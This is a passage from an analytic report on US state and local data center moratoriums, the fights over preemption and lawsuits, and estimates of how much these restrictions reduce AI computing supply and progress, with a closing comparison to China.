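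The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 49.8 GW, about 20% of the US pipeline, at risk of delay, Utility Dive reported. The fairer comparison is with the 21 GW in moratorium areas. The estimate is not comparable to the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay, because a project at risk may still open on time.

The delay may be short. ERCOT was due to classify projects by August 7, so a restart in mid-December would put the process about four months behind. But an ERCOT official said the operator had planned a similar verification over the following months anyway, and doing it early should save some time later. Many projects that fail the audit would never have been built, and removing them could speed up the study of the others. BloombergNEF's estimate that data centers could lose $8 billion in revenue by the first quarter of 2027 therefore looks high.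 Few projects still waiting for a grid study in August would have opened by then.

Texas could impose a longer pause. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic challenger, said that his audit did not use all of his power and that he could call a special session of the legislature. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, proposed banning AI data centers in rural areas. Such a law would do more to relocate construction than the audit has, because it would permanently close the land outside cities where developers now have the most freedom.

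### Oregon, Pennsylvania and Maine

Oregon restricted data centers in stages. A law that took effect on June 5 barred new ones from the state's largest property tax incentive until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide*, 2026). On July 30, Governor Tina Kotek cancelled the sale of 32 acres of state land in Salem where California developers planned a $5 billion data center, but it was unclear whether this would stop the project (Dake, *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*, 2026).

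Kotek extended that decision to all state land on September 8. Her order paused unapproved requests for leases, sales, easements and land-use permits involving state property, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). The order runs until July 1, 2027, unless the governor or legislature acts sooner. Kotek's office said the state lacked authority to impose a statewide moratorium, News From The States reported. Willamette Week (2026) reported that her office did not yet know how many proposals the order affected.

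A developer on private land could largely ignore the September order unless the project needed an easement across state property. The October directive on air and water permits, which alarmed Umatilla, also applies to private land. It doesn't suspend local zoning or building permits, but a developer who can't get an air permit for backup generators may be unable to finish a project the city has approved.

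Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set standards for data centers by executive order without first pausing approvals. Developers can keep applying but must plan around the new requirements. Jeff Moerdler, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told Construction Dive that the result was "complete uncertainty". A state bill introduced by June would impose a three-year moratorium on data centers above 25 MW.

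Maine's vetoed bill would have been the first statewide moratorium, pausing data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills supported a temporary moratorium but rejected this one on April 24 because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay. Data Center Watch reports in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that the state did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council.

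| State | Action | Applies to | What stops | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Executive order, July | 50 MW or more | Certain state environmental permits | In force, with no end date in the order |
| Texas | Governor's directive, August | Large projects awaiting connection | New connections to the main grid | Audit reports due December 10 |
| Oregon | Governor's orders, September and October | New data centers, and some expansions | Use of state land; certain air and water permits | In force until July 2027 |
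| Pennsylvania | Executive order | Data center developers | Nothing automatically | Standards set; moratorium bill introduced |
| Maine | Bill passed by the legislature | More than 20 MW | Nothing | Vetoed in April |

Other states have taken steps that may make them less attractive to developers but still allow construction. Illinois paused its data center tax incentives after legislators did not act on Governor JB Pritzker's request to raise data centers' electricity rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). Massachusetts ordered more local transparency in September, according to CoStar News's *Oregon, Massachusetts join states curbing data center development* (2026).

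### Whether projects have left

Moerdler, a lawyer who advises the industry, predicts that developers who were considering New York or Pennsylvania will now look elsewhere, and that the effects will last for years whatever the states finally decide. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly traced a project from one of these states to a new site outside it.

In Texas, Skybox Datacenters and Mara, a bitcoin miner that also develops data centers, responded by joining a growing group of operators that committed to Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). A promise is easy to make, but these companies evidently preferred to keep their place in the Texas queue. A developer who left over a four-month pause would probably wait longer for power in another state.

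New York is a weaker test because it has so few data centers. A company that rules out New York before filing an application there leaves no public record. Departures from either state would also take time to detect, since a developer needs to find a new site and apply for power before anyone can identify the replacement.

If Texas kept its pause for several years, the national effect could be large, partly because many projects refused elsewhere might otherwise go there. The pause would delay those projects as well as the ones already in the queue. Webb (2026) noted in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that Texas was on course to overtake Virginia as the largest data center market.

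### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have proposed a national moratorium. The Highland County Press reported that Sanders has called for a "blanket moratorium" on permits for data centers, and Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year* (2026) names both in describing calls to halt construction. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to during Trump's term because he supports the industry.

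Under a complete national moratorium, blocked projects could relocate only abroad. Johor's growth suggests that some could. But Johor has only about 7 GW planned, while SemiAnalysis expects about 62 GW to open in 2028. Replacing that one year of growth would take nearly nine times Johor's planned capacity, all built and powered at the same time. The US government also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, which would further limit where projects could go.

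The effect of a national moratorium would depend heavily on whether it exempted projects already under construction, which total about 57 GW in Cleanview's data. If Congress let developers finish them, US capacity could keep growing for a couple of years, as Ireland's did after Dublin stopped new connections. Without that exemption, the loss of new capacity would begin almost immediately, and foreign sites could not make it up in time. A national moratorium would therefore come closest to halting construction, though it would still send some overseas.

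### State preemption and the fracking bans

States can also remove local governments' power to refuse a project, which lawyers call preemption. The closest precedent involves hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which drillers pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. Many towns tried to ban it in the 2010s, and their success depended on the state:

- Texas: Voters in Denton banned fracking in November 2014. Six months later, Abbott signed a law that took most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban.
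- Colorado: In 2016, the state supreme court struck down a ban in Longmont and a five-year moratorium in Fort Collins because they conflicted with state law. A 2019 law gave local governments more control.
- Ohio: In 2015, the state supreme court ruled that Munroe Falls could not enforce its own permit rules against a driller who had a state permit.
- Pennsylvania: A 2012 law required municipalities to allow drilling in every zone. The state supreme court struck down that requirement the next year.
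- New York: The state's highest court upheld town bans in 2014, and the state then banned fracking itself.

Fort Collins is the most relevant case to data center moratoriums because the court rejected the city's argument that a temporary measure did not interfere with state policy. Denton shows how quickly a legislature can act when it supports an industry.

States had stronger reasons to override fracking bans, however. Oil and gas can be extracted only where they lie, so a local ban left them in the ground and cost mineral rights owners money. If a town refuses a data center, the state can still get the investment if the developer builds in another town there, so preemption is less necessary. A legislature would have more reason to preempt if so many towns refused that developers began leaving the state.

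States also already regulated drilling in detail, so judges could find that local bans conflicted with state law. Data centers mostly come under ordinary local zoning. If states write detailed rules for them, as New York plans to, developers may argue that those rules override stricter local ones.

The state bills of 2026 mostly sought to restrict data centers rather than override local bans. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June. Bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would stop local governments from approving data centers, overriding towns that want them. Pennsylvania's bill would expressly let municipalities prohibit data centers. That would be a significant change, because courts there generally require a municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere within its borders. As of June 8, all four bills had been introduced but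 not passed.

Some states are making power easier to get even as others restrict it. Ohio has adopted rules that can allow approval of certain dedicated power projects in as little as 45 days, according to the news digest Particle News. Faster approvals help developers who already have a site, but they don't override a town's zoning.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Developers have had more success overriding local decisions in court than in legislatures. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for Related Digital's planned data center campus. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. Michigan law does not let a community prohibit a use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable location. The township settled in October, and the project went ahead under a consent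 judgment, a court-enforceable agreement.

The township had refused one project and had not adopted a moratorium, but places that adopt one face a similar threat of lawsuits. A small government may be unable to afford a case even if it would have won. Settling lets it negotiate conditions on the project, and it might get none if it lost in court. A lawsuit costs the developer little compared with a campus worth billions of dollars, and it may be quicker than starting again elsewhere.

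Hill County, Texas, and Olive Branch, Mississippi, both withdrew moratoriums soon after developers sued. Hill County was especially vulnerable because it lacked zoning power. A moratorium with clear legal authority, a fixed end date and a planning study is harder to defeat in court, and it may expire before the case is decided. Permanent bans last long enough to be worth challenging, so more lawsuits are likely as towns replace their pauses with permanent rules.

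Data center opponents also sue. In Lansing, New York, the town dropped a proposed moratorium, and its zoning board later treated TeraWulf's data center at a former coal plant as a use the zoning code already allowed. Local groups then challenged that decision in court, according to *New York Moratoria*, a page of Bommarito's dataset. TeraWulf expected to have 138 MW ready in 2026 and has the rights to develop up to 400 MW.

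### Unincorporated and federal land

A developer can avoid a city's ban by building just outside the city limits. This is easiest in Texas, where the county usually cannot zone the land either, as the proposals outside San Marcos show. In states where counties do have zoning power, the developer must deal with a county board instead of a city council, and the board may be no more receptive.

Developers can avoid local zoning more fully by building on federal land. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, a town generally cannot apply its zoning code to the federal government's own projects. A private company that leases the land has less certain protection, and it may still need state air permits. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River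 in South Carolina. These sites have room for large campuses, but they can replace only a small part of the private land developers use, and each still needs a great deal of power.

Trump also signed an order that month to speed up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand. The order helps projects that have to cross a protected wetland or use federal land. But most of the refusals in the previous sections came from councils, county boards and zoning commissions, and faster federal permits don't change those votes.

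The administration has also supported the industry in court. The Justice Department joined litigation over Elon Musk's data centers in Memphis and argued that blocking them could threaten military operations, Particle News reported. That argument might help a company with large defense contracts, but it would be harder to make for an ordinary colocation project.

Congress could go further and limit local zoning directly. In 1996, it barred local governments from prohibiting wireless service and required them to decide on cell tower applications within a reasonable time. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not propose such limits for data centers. It called for a federal law to override many state AI rules but excluded data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

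### Which force was stronger in late 2026

Overrides were more effective for individual projects. Saline Township's refusal held up construction for only weeks, and Hill County's moratorium lasted about a month. The state pauses covered much more capacity but mostly suspended one kind of approval, and developers could keep preparing their sites.

State policy still moved in the opponents' favor. Abbott, who overrode a city in 2015 to protect the drilling industry, stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid in 2026 while running for reelection. Developers who once asked governors to overrule hostile towns now have to worry that governors may block them too. Winning in court against a town also helps a developer less if the state then withholds a permit or a power connection.

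That could change if the states' new rules are easy to meet. Texas may start connecting data centers again in early 2027 with fewer speculative projects in the queue, and companies that pass its audit could get power faster than they would have before the pause. Oregon's legislature will have to decide in its 2027 session whether to replace Kotek's orders with a moratorium that also binds cities and counties.

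## The effect on the supply of AI computing

A refusal or a pause reduces the supply of AI computing only if a company would otherwise have had the chips, power and money to fill the building. In 2026 finished data centers with power were scarce, mainly because grid connections and equipment deliveries were slow. Most projects due in 2027 were already under way, so the 2026 refusals will have more effect from 2028. Estimates of the loss range from about 0.5% to about 16% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, with moderate assumptions giving about 3%.

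### The scarcest input

To add computing capacity, a company needs chips, power, electrical equipment, construction workers and an approved site. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the input in shortest supply determines how much capacity can be added.

Suppose chipmakers can supply enough chips next year for 20 GW of data centers, and developers have approved, powered sites for 25 GW. Companies would open 20 GW even if local governments refused 3 GW of those sites, because the chips would go to the remaining 22 GW. But if developers had sites for only 18 GW, the same refusals would cut the total from 18 GW to 15 GW.

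Even when power is scarce, refusing a data center doesn't always reduce the country's computing capacity. If a utility has 500 MW to offer and two developers want it, a county that refuses one developer leaves the power for the other. The country loses capacity only if nobody else can use that power, for example because every town near the substation has also refused.

Developers need approval years before they need chips, so the effect of a 2026 refusal on computing supply depends on which input is scarcest in 2028 or 2029, when the building might have opened. A chip shortage in 2026 is a poor predictor of that.

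### What was scarce in 2026

Low vacancy in data centers suggests that chips are not the only shortage, since a shortage of chips alone would leave finished buildings empty. In the first half of 2026, vacancy in the eight main North American markets was 1.4%, according to the real estate firm CBRE, and rents rose for every size of lease. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists only 10.8 MW available in Northern Virginia, out of nearly 4,500 MW. Low vacancy isn't conclusive, though, because a tenant can lease a building and then wait months for computers to put in it.

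Capacity under construction in the eight markets reached a record 7.48 GW in mid-2026, according to CBRE. It had fallen from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.99 GW at the end of 2025, the first decline since 2020 and one often cited as a sign that the boom was stalling. CBRE at first attributed delays to permitting, zoning and the difficulty of getting power, and did not expect a new high in 2026. When it announced the record, it attributed the earlier decline to power-related delays alone.

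The 0.36 GW decline, which CBRE measured in the wholesale leasing market of eight areas, was also small compared with construction across North America. It was about 1% of the more than 35 GW that JLL, another real estate firm, counted under construction there early in 2026 (GlobeSt, 2026). *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that JLL's count had reached 66 GW by the middle of the year, including 28 GW that owners were building for themselves.

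| Input | Evidence of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Chips | In May, Moody's saw semiconductor shortages as a more acute near-term limit than local opposition |
| Grid power | CBRE found capacity largely booked through 2030 in most markets |
| Electrical equipment | The slowest items take 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, and makers of large equipment have orders for three to four years |
| Labor | CBRE reported a shortage of electricians, plumbers, mechanics and other workers, especially at remote sites |
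| Approved sites | CBRE now considers local approval as critical to choosing a site as power and fiber |

Power was probably the scarcest of these for new projects. If the grid can supply little additional power before 2030, many of the sites counties refused in 2026 could not have opened on time anyway. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, also found that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums. Channel Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported in August that equipment shortages and limited grid capacity had held back construction.

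CBRE's reports don't fully settle whether power or community support is the greater constraint. The mid-2026 report calls power and delivery times the most decisive factors in site selection, but elsewhere describes community engagement as a constraint "on par with power procurement". These can both be true because a developer needs power and approval at the same place. Land prices also show how scarce such places have become, with some land in Northern Virginia and the Northeast selling for more than $8 million an acre. Even at that price, land would be only about a sixth of the cost of a fully equipped data center as spread out as Project Sail, so companies can afford to bid for the remaining sites.

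Refusals can take a long time to affect construction. Georgia had more jurisdictions considering or adopting moratoriums than any other state, yet Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in 2026 as the busiest construction market in North America, with 2,882 MW under construction, up 52% in a year. Most of those buildings got their approvals before the moratoriums spread. In Northern Virginia, where land and permits have been hard to get for longer, construction grew by 16.5%, more slowly than the year before.

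EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that projects due in 2028 or later face greater risk from opposition, with Texas and Georgia the riskiest states. If utilities and equipment makers catch up with demand by then while towns keep refusing data centers, approved sites could become the scarcest input to AI computing.

### Capital spending and company warnings

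The backlash did not lead the largest companies to cut their budgets. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year guidance, shown in the table in billions of dollars, is about 75% above their 2025 spending.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
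| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | About 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, which is the only sign of a building shortage in these figures. The cut is less than 1% of what the four companies plan to spend, and Fitzgerald does not connect the late deliveries to local opposition.

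Microsoft told investors in an October 2025 filing that it faced "community opposition, local moratoriums and hyper-local dissent" that could impede or delay construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025). Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much capacity Microsoft expected to lose. Microsoft's spending rose substantially over the following year.

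Construction delays are expensive once a company has bought the chips for a building. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. If that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch AI estimates, a year in storage would waste about $5 billion per gigawatt. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to move chips to any building that is ready, which limits the loss when one locality refuses a data center.

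Money could become the scarcest input. If AI computers filled all of the 62 GW of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028, the total cost at Epoch AI's rates would be about $2.7 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, but their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has fallen by 70% in a year. They can borrow, and other companies are building too. But if investors become unwilling to pay for that much growth, many of the sites lost to opposition would have stayed empty anyway.

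### An estimate of the national loss

The formula for lost gigawatt-years gives a rough national figure to compare with expected supply. SemiAnalysis expects roughly 100 GW to open in 2027 and 2028, which would provide about 500 gigawatt-years over five years of operation.

The low case includes only the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay. It assumes that all those projects are real and open a year late, since 12 months is the most common moratorium length. It also assumes that the projects cancelled after denials and protests either would have failed anyway or have replacements that open on time.

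The high case adds two groups of projects, the first of which is cancelled projects. EconoTimes reports at least $260 billion in cancellations accompanied by local opposition in 2026. That is about 22 GW at $12 billion per gigawatt, the approximate value of the projects Heatmap counted as cancelled in the first quarter. This estimate is generous, because opposition may not have caused every cancellation, and Relae counted only slightly more for the whole period since 2024.

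The second group is half of the 21 GW in areas with local moratoriums. It allows for the possibility that councils extend their pauses and delay far more projects than SemiAnalysis expects.

| Assumption | Low case | High case, cancelled projects | High case, moratorium areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked capacity (B) | 2.3 GW | 22 GW | 10.5 GW |
| Attrition (a) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share that opens eventually (r) | 1 | One third | 1 |
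| Delay (d) | 1 year | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Period (H) | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Loss in gigawatt-years | 2.3 | 66 | 15.8 |

The value of one third for r comes from Data Center Watch's first report, in which two of the six blocked projects had come back in some form. This value is probably too low because it leaves out replacements by other companies. The attrition rate of 0.25 is a guess, based on the assumption that most developers who reach a public fight are serious. The two-year delay is also a guess, based on the time needed for a new approval and power connection.

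The estimated loss ranges from about 0.5% of the planned 500 gigawatt-years in the low case to about 16% in the high case. A middle case could start from the 8.2 GW that Heatmap counted as cancelled between January 2025 and March 2026. The loss is about 3% if half of that capacity was real, half of the real projects open 18 months late, and the 2.3 GW in moratorium areas opens a year late.

The result depends most on how much capacity is cancelled. Assuming 8.2 GW of cancellations instead of 22 GW in the high case halves the total loss. Raising r from one third to 0.8 lowers the loss only from 16% to 12%, partly because the projects that return are still two years late.

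The Texas pause would add to the loss. If half of the 49.8 GW that BloombergNEF considered at risk is actually built but opens four months late, the high case rises to about 18%. But some of that capacity was due after 2028, so not all of it should be compared with these 100 GW.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out refusals after 2026 and projects that developers never proposed because of a moratorium. But it also assumes that chips, power and money would have been available for every real project, which is doubtful and could make it too high.

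Before any of the late projects opened, the country would be missing 2.3 GW in the low case, which the industry would add in about two weeks at the rate SemiAnalysis expects for 2028. In the high case, the country would be missing 27 GW, or about five months of additions at that rate.

### Training campuses and smaller sites

AI companies use computing for training models and for inference, which means running the models for customers. Training can take place far from users, but the largest campuses need a gigawatt or more at one site. Inference can be spread over many buildings, some of which need to be near users. CBRE expects demand to shift toward sites of 25 to 75 MW for inference and other work that needs fast responses. It also reports growing demand for urban sites of 2 to 20 MW.

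Smaller data centers are easier to place, and many are exempt from the rules. Those below 25 MW are not covered in Montgomery County or in the Ohio cities that banned larger ones, and New York's pause applies only at 50 MW and above. But an inference site near users has to be in or near a metropolitan area, where local bans are most common, while a training campus can avoid the suburbs.

Splitting a project into smaller sites requires more hearings and approvals, but it reduces the risk from any one council. A company could build 1 GW as one campus or as 20 sites of 50 MW. If each proposal has a 60% chance of approval, the average result is 600 MW in both cases. The single campus would yield either the full 1 GW or nothing, while a company with 20 proposals can expect to get roughly half of its capacity or more.

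Training a leading model may not require a site as large as the campuses. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the state of the art.

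An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. About 29,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would need about 40 MW, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. A 40 MW data center is much easier to replace than a 1,000 MW campus.

Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter, guesses in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's next large training run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would require 15 times as many H100s for the same 100 days, drawing about 600 MW, although newer chips would use less power. Companies also need computing power to run many experiments at once and serve customers while they train.

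A company that loses a site can choose which work to cut back. It might delay a product or limit free users to keep its main training run on schedule. A 5% loss of computing would therefore not necessarily slow its most important training by 5%.

### On-site power and building elsewhere

Developers are increasingly generating their own power because the grid has so little spare capacity. CBRE reports that new projects include gas generators, fuel cells, and wind or solar power with batteries, and it expects small nuclear reactors to become practical as early as 2035. In West Texas, large projects continued to turn on their power in the first half of 2026. CBRE expects the region to be among the top five North American colocation markets by 2028.

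However, on-site generation can make approval harder, because a gas plant adds noise and pollution and needs an air permit. A refusal blocks both the data center and its power supply.

Construction has already shifted toward places with land and energy, which JLL calls frontier markets. They include West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas. Between JLL's two 2026 reports, the capacity under construction in these markets rose from about 22 to 51 GW, and their share of the total rose from 64% to 77%. Construction in established markets also grew, from about 13 to 15 GW, so the frontier's growth did not come from an overall decline elsewhere. Cheap land and available power could explain most of the shift without any moratoriums.

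Canada is the nearest foreign alternative. According to CBRE, Alberta lets operators build their own power plants and has plenty of cheap gas. Meta plans a $13 billion data center north of Edmonton, and Amazon plans a $4.3 billion campus near Calgary. Alberta charges large data centers a levy of up to 2%, but operators that supply their own power pay less.

Companies would have little room to move computing abroad quickly. Global data center vacancy fell to 6.7% in early 2026, according to CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can't Keep Up with Demand* (2026), so they would mostly have to build. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that Europe, the Middle East and Africa together will have about 14 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, and Asia and the Pacific outside China about 15 GW. Moving 10 GW from the United States to Europe, the Middle East and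 Africa would require expanding capacity there by about 70%.

### What a loss of computing means for AI progress

AI models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing, so less computing does not slow AI in direct proportion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's measurements of its models in December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in their capabilities in recent years, 机器之心 reported. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run.

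Kaplan still considered computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. Better algorithms therefore depend partly on computing, so losing a data center can slow the research that would have made other data centers more productive.

One simple model puts a number on this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

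(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply about 156 GW of US data centers at the end of 2028. At its worst, the high case would remove 27 GW of that, or about 17%. If research computing fell by the same share, software progress would be about 8% slower, according to the equation. In the low case, it would be less than 1% slower. Companies would probably protect their research computing, so the real effect could be smaller.

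Efficiency gains could more quickly offset the loss of computing for running models. Meta told investors that it expected to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, Fitzgerald reports. At that rate, about a month of improvement would make up for a 17% loss of computing. But the target is ambitious, and cheaper models attract more use, so Meta might still want every data center it could get.

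### Slowing AI and competing with China

Some people, including leaders of AI companies, want AI to slow down because they fear that companies will lose control of it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. That delay is longer than the two weeks of lost growth in the low case and shorter than the five months in the high case.

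But a zoning moratorium is a poor substitute for such a plan. It ends when the council has written its rules, whether or not AI companies have made their models safer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tying limits to progress in monitoring and understanding AI behavior, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A moratorium also applies equally to a data center that stores hospital records and one that trains a dangerous model.

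People who want a slowdown disagree about how much restricting computing could achieve. backslashN calls Anthropic's low training figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computers, because a smaller cluster is easier to hide. But Tadepalli argues that limits on research computing look more effective after a correction to an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. By Tadepalli's account, that share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing Anthropic gave its researchers.

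Others fear that refusals will help China overtake the United States. JLL warns, similarly, that local opposition could constrain the construction the country needs to stay competitive in AI. It cites polling in which 79% of Americans supported US leadership in AI but only 14% supported data center development in their own community. JLL earns money from data center deals, so it has an interest in seeing more data centers approved.

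China's main advantage in AI is its electricity supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of that supply, which could help China narrow the gap with the US. But China is short of advanced chips, partly because of US export controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

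Cottier and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, can supply 286 MW to AI computers. They also estimated which chips Huawei had installed, and put the capacity of the operating chips at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

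Local refusals are therefore unlikely to end the US lead over China. Everlyn and colleagues put US data center capacity at 56 GW at the end of 2026 and China's at more than 24 GW, and the gap in computing power is wider because US companies have better chips. Local refusals in the United States do not ease China's chip shortage. Even in the high case, the United States would have about 129 GW at the end of 2028.

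The lead does not prevent China from training strong models. At the same rate of useful work per H100, Horinger could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A Chinese company with algorithms as good as Anthropic's could train a comparable model there, though it would have much less computing for experiments and serving users. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's systems to improve substantially by 2030 without catching up with Nvidia's. As China's chip shortage eases, its power supply will become more useful, so losing US sites in 2028 or 2029 could reduce the lead more than losing them in 2026.
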